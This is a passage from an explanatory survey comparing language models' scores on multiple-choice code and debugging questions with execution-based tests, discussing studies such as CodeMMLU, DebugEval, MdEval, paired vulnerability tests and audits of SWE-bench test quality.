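A student who can write a loop has usually also practised reading loops and predicting what they do. A language model learns from a vast amount of finished code, so it might be much better at one of these skills than the others.

Some evidence suggests that the programs that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a given output matched a program and its input. It then predicted their successes from features that make code hard for people, such as its length and number of branches. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these features scored 0.63, while separate models trained to predict the successes scored 0.86. So the models' failures follow a pattern that these features mostly don't capture.

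The human and model studies also tend to measure different things. The ETS correlations compare students with other students, while most of the model studies below compare problems within a single model. Suppose that students answer 20 questions by choosing and write solutions to the same 20. Strong students miss two in each format, average students miss five and weak students miss eight. Across students, the two scores correlate perfectly. But each student could miss completely different problems in the two formats. A low correlation across problems for one model therefore doesn't contradict a high correlation across people. (Whether the formats put models in the same order is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

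### Writing a program and misjudging its output

*Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that would be strange in a student. A short Python program asks for a number and prints `int(value) / len(value)`, the number divided by how many characters the user typed. If a division by zero occurs, the program prints a message about bad input instead.

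ChatGPT explained this program correctly line by line and wrote a correct version from a description of what it should do. But when asked what the program prints if the user types 0, it chose the complaint. The correct answer was 0.0, because the text "0" has one character and the program therefore divides 0 by 1.

This is one example from one early chatbot. The main study gave 530 multiple-choice questions from three Python courses to several older OpenAI models. The best of them, text-davinci-003, answered 65.5% correctly. Its results on the questions that contained code varied a lot:

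| What the question asks for | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a blank in the code | 13 | 84.6% |
| Finish a statement about the code | 27 | 81.5% |
| Predict the output | 110 | 48.2% |
| Judge whether a statement is true | 23 | 43.5% |
| Pick the true or false statement | 26 | 42.3% |
| Other | 159 | 66.7% |

All of these questions are multiple choice, so the format alone can't explain the differences. The model did well when it had to complete something, which is close to what it was trained to do, and badly when it had to work out what code does. But some categories are tiny, and the questions differ in difficulty and number of options.

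Savelka and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a distinction from research on human programmers, who keep track of both what a program is for and what it does when it runs. Training text contains a lot of code with comments about its purpose, but probably few records of code running, so a model could learn a program's purpose much better than its behaviour. That would fit the ChatGPT example, since a program with a guard against division by zero looks as though it should print the error message when someone enters zero.

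### Judging plausible wrong programs

If that explanation is right, models should struggle most when a program doesn't do what it was meant to do. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* using "counterfeits", their name for model-written programs that are wrong but pass some basic check. For HumanEval problems, for example, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of a large set of tests. Each problem in the test sets came with five correct programs and five counterfeits.

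In the first task, models judged whether a program was correct. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to approve counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. The correction for guessing lowers those scores to 20% and 60%.

In one case, the problem was to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The counterfeit only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it would accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one. GPT-3.5 approved it, but when asked to write the function itself, GPT-3.5 correctly accounted for the order of the brackets.

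The second task was to predict a program's output without seeing the problem description. Models did much worse when a counterfeit's output was wrong, and they often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, as even GPT-4 sometimes did. One counterfeit returned `False` as soon as it found any closing bracket, which would reject every properly matched pair. GPT-4's explanation was that the check didn't apply because the closing bracket came after the opening one. The function should have taken that order into account, but the code had no condition for it.

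In the third task, models had to repair counterfeits knowing only that the programs were wrong. In most settings, a model was less likely to succeed than if it had ignored the faulty program and written a new one.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether models understood programs better on problems they could solve easily. How easily a model solved a problem had almost no relationship to how well it judged programs' correctness, and at most a modest one to how well it predicted their outputs or repaired them. The design of the test sets probably weakened these relationships, because every problem needed five correct programs and five counterfeits. That would exclude problems a model always or never solved, where a link would be easiest to see.

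These results are also old. The researchers could afford to run GPT-4 on only some of the data, and it was already far better than the other models. They showed that CodeLlama often wrote code it couldn't judge, but this weakness was clearly shrinking by 2024.

### Writing a function and tracing it

*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) compared writing code with tracing its execution on the same problems. Models were given reference solutions to 161 HumanEval problems and had to list, in order, the line numbers that Python would execute for a given input. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced every test input correctly for only 47% of the problems.

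A problem-by-problem comparison of the two skills used Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote working solutions to 80.4% of HumanEval but fully traced at most 25.5% of the reference solutions. The problems were ranked once by how many tests the model's own solution failed and again by how closely its traces matched the real ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 when the model answered directly and −0.05 when it reasoned first, so problems that were harder for the model to solve were not generally harder for it to trace.

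The overlap between failures supports the same conclusion. Of the problems that the model failed to trace, it had also failed to write 17% when answering directly and about 20% when reasoning first. It failed to write 19.6% of all problems, so the overlap is about what you would expect if the two kinds of failure were unrelated.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. About four-fifths of the solutions passed every test and tied for first place, so the ranking depends mostly on the remaining 32 or so problems. Tracing also gets harder as the trace gets longer, which has little to do with understanding. A loop over 60 items is no harder to write than a loop over three, but its trace is 20 times as long. The stronger models' accuracy fell sharply once a trace reached about 25 lines, and most human programmers would make mistakes in a 40-line trace too. Some models also lost marks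 for listing lines in the wrong format. Beger and Dutta therefore show that writing a function doesn't require the ability to produce a perfect record of its execution.

### What has changed by 2026

Current models now rarely make mistakes like those in the 2023 study. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) reports that frontier models reliably trace simple code from a first programming course, while models of up to 14 billion parameters still struggle. It also reports that models are much better at identifying the misconception behind a student's wrong answer in a true-or-false format than in an open question. Some of that difference may come from guessing, which gets about half of true-or-false questions right.

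Longer traces remain hard for models that can't run code. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated 6,840 editing tasks whose size they could control. In some, the model had to work out which branches of a program would run to know which code to edit, which could take up to 200 steps of calculation. Without tools, models such as GPT-5.5 became less accurate as the number of steps grew. Agents stayed close to perfect because they could run the function and see the result.

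A model that fails an execution-prediction question may still be a capable agent, since an agent can run the program to get the answer. Tracing code mentally is more useful to a model that has to write a solution in one go. In *SolidCoder*, Lee and Huang (2026) estimate how much such a model might gain from help. They took a system in which GPT-4o checks its code by imagining how it runs, and replaced the imagined runs with real ones. They also made the model consider unusual inputs before it started. Together, the changes raised pass@1 by 0.6 points on HumanEval, to 95.7%, and by 4.3 points on CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems. Poor mental tracing can account for only part of those gains.

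Agents that can run code still need to understand it. Balepur and colleagues built another task in which an agent gets two classes with overlapping code and has to move the shared logic into a parent class while keeping every difference between the two. The edits are small, but the agent has to notice differences that are sometimes only a single line. As the classes got longer, accuracy fell steeply and the agents spent much more effort on reading and analysis.

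The same researchers looked at agents' attempts at real tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Attempts in which the agent took more actions to read and analyse code succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.20), as did attempts in which it edited more lines (−0.16). Both correlations are weak, and an agent may read more because it is already stuck. The class-merging experiment is better evidence, because the researchers controlled how much code the agent had to understand. It suggests that for current agents, understanding code is part of writing it, even if tracing every step is not.

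### The same problems in both formats

Most of these studies changed the task as well as the format:

| | Choose from options | Give a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what code does | Savelka and colleagues' output questions | Gu and colleagues' output predictions, CoCoNUT |
| Supply code that works | CodeMMLU's completion questions | HumanEval |

A gap between HumanEval and CoCoNUT scores could arise because writing code differs from tracing it, so the gap isn't evidence about multiple choice. Only a comparison of the two cells in the bottom row isolates the effect of the format. CodeMMLU allows this comparison because its completion questions are HumanEval problems with answer options added.

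Here are the HumanEval scores that Manh and colleagues list for some models, next to the average multiple-choice score over the four positions of the answer key:

| Model | Writes the function | Chooses the function | Choosing, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 40.5% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B (base) | 43.2% | 54.6% | 39.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 72.0% | 54.6% | 39.4% |
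| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.2% | 58.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Phind-CodeLlama have the same multiple-choice average, but one writes a working function 43% of the time and the other 72%. GPT-4o and Phind-CodeLlama do worse when HumanEval is converted to multiple choice, as Manh and colleagues say models do, but Mixtral does better at choosing than at writing, even after the correction for guessing.

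They also compared the formats problem by problem. They expected a model to get mostly the same problems right in both, but report that the number of problems with matching results was "unexpectedly low". Models often wrote a correct function for a problem but failed to choose one, or chose a correct function but failed to write one.

#### Two readings of the disagreement

Manh and colleagues conclude that code-writing tests overstate what models understand. HumanEval has been public for years, so a model might reproduce a solution from memory without knowing why it works. Asking it to choose among four similar programs would then reveal that lack of understanding.

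This could be part of the explanation, and GPT-3.5's mistake with the brackets shows that a model can write code without being able to judge it. But the correct option is the public HumanEval solution, so a model that has memorized it should have an advantage at choosing too. Memorization also can't explain why a model sometimes chose the right function but couldn't write one, whereas lucky guesses easily can.

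The rival reading is that the multiple-choice format adds errors of its own. Take an imaginary model for which choosing and writing are exactly the same skill. It knows how to solve 70% of the problems. It writes a correct function for every problem it knows and for none of the others, and it can always recognise the right option for a problem it knows. Now add some of the faults from earlier sections, with the answer keys spread evenly over the four letters:

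| How the imaginary model answers | Multiple-choice score | Correlation with writing, across problems |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses when it doesn't know | 77.5% | 0.82 |
| Also never chooses option A | 60.0% | 0.47 |
| Also gives an unreadable reply one time in five | 48.0% | 0.37 |

So a correlation of 0.37 is possible even if choosing correct code and writing it are the same skill. The second row is plausible, since Phind-CodeLlama scored 6.1% when the correct answer was at A and 90.9% when it was at B. Questions with two correct options would lower the correlation further, and so would luck in the writing test, because a model may solve a borderline problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

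For the weaker models in CodeMMLU, the rival explanation seems much more likely. CodeLlama-7B-Python answered B almost regardless of the question, so we can learn almost nothing about its understanding from its choices. GPT-4o's results are harder to explain this way, because it had only a mild position bias and still chose the right function less often than its HumanEval score would suggest. Memorised solutions, flawed questions and a real difference between choosing and writing code could all have contributed.

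#### An experiment that would separate them

The correction that ETS researchers used for students could help settle this for models. A tester would have a model write several solutions to each problem and answer each multiple-choice question several times, rotating the options through every position. The tester would also need a reliable method for reading the replies. The repeats would show how consistently the model does on each problem in each format, and the tester could use that to correct the correlation between the formats for luck.

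Half of the problems should be old and public, and half should be new enough that no solution could be in the training data. The options would need checking too, so that each question has exactly one that works. The readings then predict different results:

| Corrected agreement on old problems | Corrected agreement on new problems | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The format caused the disagreement |
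| Low | High | Memory inflates the writing scores |
| Low | Low | Choosing and writing are partly separate skills |

It would also help to vary when the model sees the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* did this with 27 models on 15 question-answering benchmarks. In some runs the model saw the options before it reasoned, and in others it had to answer without any options. Reasoning models were especially good at using the options, and sometimes scored much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. For code, the tester could have the model write its own function before revealing the four options. If the model scores higher when it sees the options from the start, it is probably relying on comparison or elimination, which wouldn't help it write a function from scratch.

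HumanEval is now too easy for this experiment. Lee and Huang reached 95.7% on it with GPT-4o, failing only about seven of the 164 problems. That is too few to show whether a model fails the same problems when writing code as when choosing it.

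## What do multiple-choice questions show about debugging?

Writing a function starts from nothing, so a list of finished functions is an awkward way to test it. Debugging looks like a better match for multiple choice, because the programmer already has code to judge. But debugging is several jobs, and a list of options removes part of each one:

| Step | Multiple-choice version | Work that the options remove |
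|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Is this program correct? What happens when it runs? | Thinking of inputs that might break it |
| Reproduce it | Which of these tests triggers the bug? | Installing the software and writing the test |
| Locate the cause | Which of these four lines is wrong? | Searching the rest of the code |
| Name the cause | Which type of error is this? | Explaining what the code does wrong |
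| Repair it | Which of these edits fixes it? | Writing the edit |
| Check the repair | Which of these two versions has the bug? | Running tests and looking for new faults |

Each question also reveals the results of earlier debugging steps. A question about which line is wrong reveals that there is a bug, and a choice of four repairs usually shows roughly where it is. In real debugging, a programmer may find out only after a failed repair that they were looking in the wrong place.

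### Noticing that a program is wrong

CodeMMLU's execution questions come closest to testing the first step of debugging. Manh and colleagues ran both working and faulty programs to get the answer keys. The options are outcomes such as a crash, an exceeded limit or a normal run.

The answer options don't include "wrong answer". The faulty `longest_run` runs without an error and returns 0 instead of 2, so its correct label would be that nothing abnormal happened. These options can test whether a model predicts a crash, but not whether it notices a bug that produces a wrong number without crashing. Manh and colleagues also describe questions about a program's output on a given input, which could reveal such a bug if the model knows what the output should be.

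Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) include programs that give wrong answers in *CodeJudge-Eval*. They collected 1,860 Python programs that 16 language models wrote for 457 programming problems, and ran each program on its problem's tests. The model being tested sees a problem and a program and picks a verdict. The hardest version has nine verdicts, which distinguish combinations of wrong answers, crashes and timeouts. The easiest has three: correct, doesn't compile, or has some other error.

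About 81% of the programs belong in the "other error" category, which makes accuracy misleading:

| Who answers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.8% | 25.7% |
| Always "other error" | 81.2% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 50.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower accuracy than a rule that never looks at the code. Zhao and colleagues recommend macro F1 instead. For each verdict, F1 combines precision *P* (how often the model is right when it gives that verdict) with recall *R* (how many of the programs that deserve the verdict receive it):

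F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. A model that always answered "other error" would have 81.2% precision and 100% recall on that verdict, for an F1 of 89.6%. It would score zero on the other two, so its macro F1 would be 29.9%. Claude clearly has the best macro F1 of the group.

Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o wrote correct solutions to 120 of the problems but judged other models' programs correctly on only 31 of those. This may exaggerate the gap between writing and judging, because there are about four programs per problem. If a problem counts only when the model judges all of them correctly, a model that is right about each program 72% of the time would succeed on about 26% of problems, which is GPT-4o's rate.

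### Is this function vulnerable?

Research on noticing faults is now most active in security. The usual question is whether a function contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. With equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions, the chance score is 50%.

Real code has far more safe functions than vulnerable ones. In one version of PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, only 3% are vulnerable (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, *SBVUL*, 2026). A detector that calls every function safe would be 97% accurate on that set but find no vulnerabilities. Balancing the set and scoring by F1 doesn't solve the problem, because a detector that flags every function would then have an F1 of 67%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

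Paired tests are much harder to fool. The model sees a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after the security fix. It gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. This is the contrast pair again, applied to defects. If a model ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p*, its chance of getting a pair right is

p(1 − p)

This is 25% for a coin toss and zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

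Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven large models this way on six sets of pairs, asking about each function three times and taking the majority verdict. They also tested 61 smaller open models on the largest set. Here are some of the results on its 1,000 pairs, with two mindless strategies for comparison:

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | Right minus wrong | F1 |
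|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52.4% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 66.7% |

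GPT-5.2 has the best F1 of these models, but mostly because it flags nearly everything. Across the 42 combinations of a large model and a set of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair, and only 0.16 with how often it got both right. Someone who chose a security tool by its F1 would therefore tend to pick the model that flags the most code.

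Of the 68 models, 65 got fewer pairs right than a coin toss would. That doesn't make them worse than a coin toss, because it would also get a quarter of the pairs exactly backwards. Opus 4.8 did that on only 1.9% of pairs, so its verdicts contain some information about which version has the flaw. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones gives a fairer score, which is zero for any model that ignores the code. Opus beats the much smaller Qwen3 8B on this score, although Qwen gets more pairs right. For 37 models, the score was too close to zero to distinguish from it.

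The test may understate how well these models understand security flaws. A model sees one function without the rest of the program, and Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work which found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Most of their pairs also get their labels from the history of security fixes, without anyone having reproduced the flaw.

Results also depend on how a model gives its answer. For six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing its input. When the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code were the same length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable one higher 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word and symbol frequencies. On the same kind of ranking, the models' written verdicts scored at most 57%, and comparing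 the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave chance-level results for all six. The activations therefore contain information about the difference between the versions that the models' answers don't reflect. That information may not be about the flaw itself, since the classifier's signal follows code that patches add, such as an extra check.

Giving the model access to the rest of the repository may help. Pinzger and colleagues built a system in which one agent looks for exploitable statements and a second tries to confirm or rule out each one. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system judged 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs correctly, while the best earlier method they list scored 33.8% on the full set of 435. The newer model could account for some of that improvement. Even with repository access, the four models they tried confirmed supposed flaws in 23% to 61% of functions that had already been fixed.

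A model can also reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found this in 30.3% of 2,394 correct verdicts from ten models. These verdicts get full credit on a yes/no question, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model found the flaw or only suspected one.

### Four lines or a whole repository

Questions about where a bug is come closer to testing whether a model can find its cause. *COAST* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DebugEval, a benchmark with four tasks: locating a bug, naming its type, recognising which of two programs has it, and repairing it. The first three are multiple choice, and the repair task requires the model to write code that passes tests.

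The location questions use programs in which GPT-4 had planted a bug. The correct answer is the faulty line, and the other three options are lines picked at random from the same program. The researchers reviewed the options by hand and removed weak ones. Even so, choosing among four lines is a small part of locating a bug.

Suppose `longest_run` belongs to a weather site with 60,000 lines of code. A user complains that July's longest hot spell appears as three days, although every day from the 25th to the 31st was hot. A question in the style of DebugEval would show the function and offer four lines:

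- A. `best = run = 0`
- B. `if t > limit:`
- C. `run += 1`
- D. `return best`

The first three lines do what they appear to do, so a model can reach D by elimination.

The complaint doesn't mention `longest_run`, so an agent working in the repository first has to find it. A search for "hot spell" might lead to the page template, then to the code that builds the monthly report, and then to the function. The agent also has to consider other possible causes. It can rule out a database query that drops the last day, because that would make the spell six days long instead of three. But a page saved on the evening of 27 July and never refreshed would show exactly three days, so the agent has to run the function on July's temperatures to distinguish this from the real bug.

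Two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one line of four. Singling out one line of 60,000 takes 16. The search can also change which model looks better, as with these two imaginary agents:

| | Finds the file | Finds the function in it | Picks the line | Completes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 60% | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Agent Q | 90% | 90% | 92% | 75% |

A four-line question measures only the third column, where P is ahead. In the repository, Q finds the bug far more often.

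Finding the buggy code is still hard for strong systems. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined bugs that the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified consistently failed to fix, even though the underlying models had already seen the correct patches. In 16 of 30 such cases, the systems failed to find the buggy code.

### Which line is the buggy one?

Another problem with the location question about `longest_run` is that it has two defensible answers. The answer key is D because one good repair changes the last line. An equally good repair updates `best` inside the `if` branch, just after `run += 1`, and someone with that repair in mind could reasonably choose C.

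Yang and colleagues avoid some of these disputes by leaving out every bug whose repair requires inserting or deleting a line. This makes their answer keys cleaner, but it excludes one of the most common programming mistakes, forgetting to include a check.

Pinzger and colleagues marked the statements that an attacker could exploit in 200 vulnerable functions, using suggestions from Opus 5.5 that two of the researchers verified. The patches for these functions changed only 37% of those statements. In 113 of the functions, the patch changed none of the exploitable statements, and 58 patches only inserted code, typically a check before the dangerous operation. If a question-writer used the changed lines as the answer key, a model that pointed to the dangerous operation would often get no credit.

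The functions were also long, with a median of 96 lines. Four random lines from a function that size will often include some that have nothing to do with the bug. (APTBench also has bug-location questions, whose results a later section compares with those of working agents.)

### Naming the mistake

Questions about a bug's category are easy to mark, but the category is rarely interesting once a programmer has found the bug. DebugEval has four categories: syntax error, reference error, logical error and multiple errors. Yang and colleagues included equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model scored 26.2% by classifying almost everything as a logical error. It got at least 99.5% of the logical errors right and at most 3.2% of any other type.

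*MDEVAL* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2024) is much broader, with 47 bug types and 20 programming languages. It includes mistakes specific to one language, such as a missing `mut` in Rust. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time, so guessing hardly affects the score. The best model tested on this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, chose the right bug type 37.0% of the time.

That low score is hard to interpret. With 47 labels, two may well describe the same bug, so a model could understand exactly what is wrong with a program and still choose a different label from the annotator's. A label also contains much less information than a diagnosis. "Logical error" is the correct category for `longest_run`, but it doesn't reveal that the function leaves out the final hot spell.

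### Do good choosers make good repairs?

CodeMMLU includes 76 multiple-choice questions about repairing code. Manh and colleagues built them by comparing the faulty and corrected versions of small programs in QuixBugs, so the right answer to each question is the real correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.7% and o3-mini 67.1%, a difference of five questions. But the models didn't also have to write the repairs, so these scores alone can't show how well multiple-choice questions measure debugging. QuixBugs would make it easy to test repairs the models wrote.

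DebugEval does have written repairs. These are the results for some of the 13 models that Yang and colleagues tested without extra training:

| Model | Locates | Names the type | Recognises | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.4% | 50.2% | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.9% | 34.3% | 81.9% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 51.4% | 27.2% | 27.4% | 50.5% |
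| Llama 3 70B | 77.5% | 43.3% | 66.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6% | 36.6% | 74.9% | 29.6% |

Random guessing would score 25% on all three choice tasks. The recognition task offers only two programs, but a model has to pick the buggy one in both orders to get credit. This task is easier than a paired security test because the programs are shown side by side, which reveals the lines that differ.

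The models rank in a different order on the choice tasks than on repair. Over the 13 models, the rank correlation with repair is 0.80 for locating bugs and 0.69 for each of the other two tasks. Llama 3 8B beats DeepSeek-Coder 33B on every choice task, yet DeepSeek-Coder repairs far more programs. Some of the mismatch may come from position bias, since a model that always picks the first program scores zero on recognition. The bugs also differ, as the repair task uses failed contest entries by human programmers, while the location task uses bugs that GPT-4 planted.

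The strongest evidence against relying on the choice scores comes from what happened when Yang and colleagues trained two models further:

| Model | Extra training | Locates | Recognises | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | None | 27.5% | 20.3% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | New debugging examples with written reasoning | 60.7% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 57.6% | 74.9% | 29.6% |
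| Llama 3 8B | Existing coding and repair data | 53.6% | 26.0% | 28.7% |

DeepSeek-Coder's location score more than doubled, but its repairs did not improve. Llama's recognition score fell sharply, while its repairs hardly changed. The small drops in repair scores could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the training mostly changed how well the models handled the question formats. Whatever the cause, a developer who used these multiple-choice scores to track progress on debugging would have been misled. A different mix of training data raised all four of DeepSeek-Coder's scores, including its repair score, which reached 49.5%, so performance on the tasks can improve together.

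#### A closer match in MdEval

MdEval gives a more favourable picture. It has 1,299 questions for each of its three tasks, and these are some of the results:

| Model | Locates (4 options) | Names the type (47 options) | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.1% | 32.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 62.9% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 17.8% | 12.3% | 57.7% |
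| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 5.4% | 42.1% |

Across the 19 models with scores on all three tasks, the rank correlation with repair is 0.91 for locating and 0.96 for naming. This is good support for the ranking claim, at least for a group that ranges from 1.5-billion-parameter models to o1-preview. Rankings agree more easily when ability varies this much, and models with similar scores on one task can still have very different scores on another. For example, GPT-4o mini repairs almost as many programs as Claude but scores 26 points lower at locating the bug.

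All 19 models located fewer bugs than they repaired, but this doesn't show that finding a bug is harder than fixing it. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models are weak at handling information about position in the code. But Llama 3.1 8B's location score of 7.0% is far below chance, and they acknowledge that some small models failed to answer in the required format. The repair prompt also describes what the program should do, so a model can ignore the bug and rewrite the program from scratch. In the location task, as they describe it, the model gets only the buggy code.

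The agreement also does not hold across programming languages. The o1-preview model repaired 91.7% of the Common Lisp programs but located only 30.0% of the bugs. In HTML, it repaired 15.5% of the programs and located 74.1% of the bugs. A model's score for locating bugs in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well it can repair code in that language.

#### Agents that search for themselves

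The DebugEval and MdEval results come from models dating from 2024 or earlier, which worked on short programs without tools. In that setting, Liu and colleagues found that models repaired code more successfully when told the bug's location. The benefit is less clear for agents working in whole repositories.

Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave repair agents suggestions from six bug-location tools. They used three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and analysed 16,248 repair attempts. The suggestions lowered pass@1 in 17 of 18 comparisons with an agent searching by itself. The changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. More accurate tools didn't reliably lead to more repairs. The agents could already search for the code, and they often recovered when a tool suggested the wrong location.

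Accurate bug locations still help these agents, cutting the tokens they used on repair by up to 39.2%, and they help more when the bug report gives few clues about where to look. Shi and colleagues also found that successful repairs don't always edit the same places as the reference patch, so an agent can miss the official location and still fix the bug. Explaining the cause of the bug improved repairs beyond what the location alone achieved. For `longest_run`, a line number or an error category wouldn't explain the cause.

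## Are execution-based tests a sound standard of comparison?

A passing test is good evidence, but not proof, that a repair works. The comparisons so far have treated it as proof. If the tests often give wrong results, a multiple-choice score could differ from them and still be right.

### What running the code establishes

To pass an execution-based test, a model must write a program that runs and gives the right results on the tested inputs, whereas a correct multiple-choice answer shows only that the model prefers one option to the others.

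Tests can also credit solutions that nobody anticipated. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers judge repairs. In one study of 177 correct repairs, 45 differed from the developer's own fix, and some of those changed a different part of the code. A multiple-choice question built around the developer's fix doesn't let a model propose an alternative.

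Test suites make mistakes in two directions, by accepting wrong programs and by rejecting correct ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, measure how well a test separates the two. They take the share of correct programs that pass it and subtract the share of wrong programs that pass it. Here is that calculation for three versions of `longest_run` with a limit of 30, where only the version ending in `return max(best, run)` is correct:

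| Test input | Expected | Original | `return max(best, run)` | `return run` | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 31, 33 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% − 50% = 0.5 |
| 31, 33, 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% − 50% = 0.5 |
| Empty list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% − 100% = 0 |

Together, the first two tests reject both wrong versions, so the pair scores 1. Testing the empty list is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish these three programs.

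### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval's problems originally came with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised that to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. EvalPlus uses ChatGPT to write some difficult inputs, generates many variations automatically, and compares each model's outputs with those of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that hadn't beaten ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones.

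They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One should check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject 31 December, and none of the original tests catches this. CodeMMLU uses HumanEval's solutions as answer keys, so unless Manh and colleagues corrected them, the keyed answer to some of its completion questions is a faulty program.

SWE-bench has a similar weakness, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the developers' other tests on three agents' passing patches from SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

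They then had a language model write tests to find inputs on which a patch and the developer's fix behave differently, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. In one case, a geometry library wrongly rejected points for having imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic simplification. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off, so the library also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

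A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

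Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, the developers' fix converts a database password to text before passing it on, and 25 patches left out the conversion. Those patches fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text. The issue, at least as the paper summarises it, was only a request to pass the password in a different way. A careful programmer might add the conversion anyway, but calling patches without it wrong seems a bit harsh.

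Yu, Cao and colleagues checked for this problem and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests too closely tied to the developer's fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the figures above. An earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the estimated error rate depends a lot on how thoroughly someone looks for faults.

### Correct programs that fail

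OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.

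For example, one task asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working patch that uses a different name fails immediately. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

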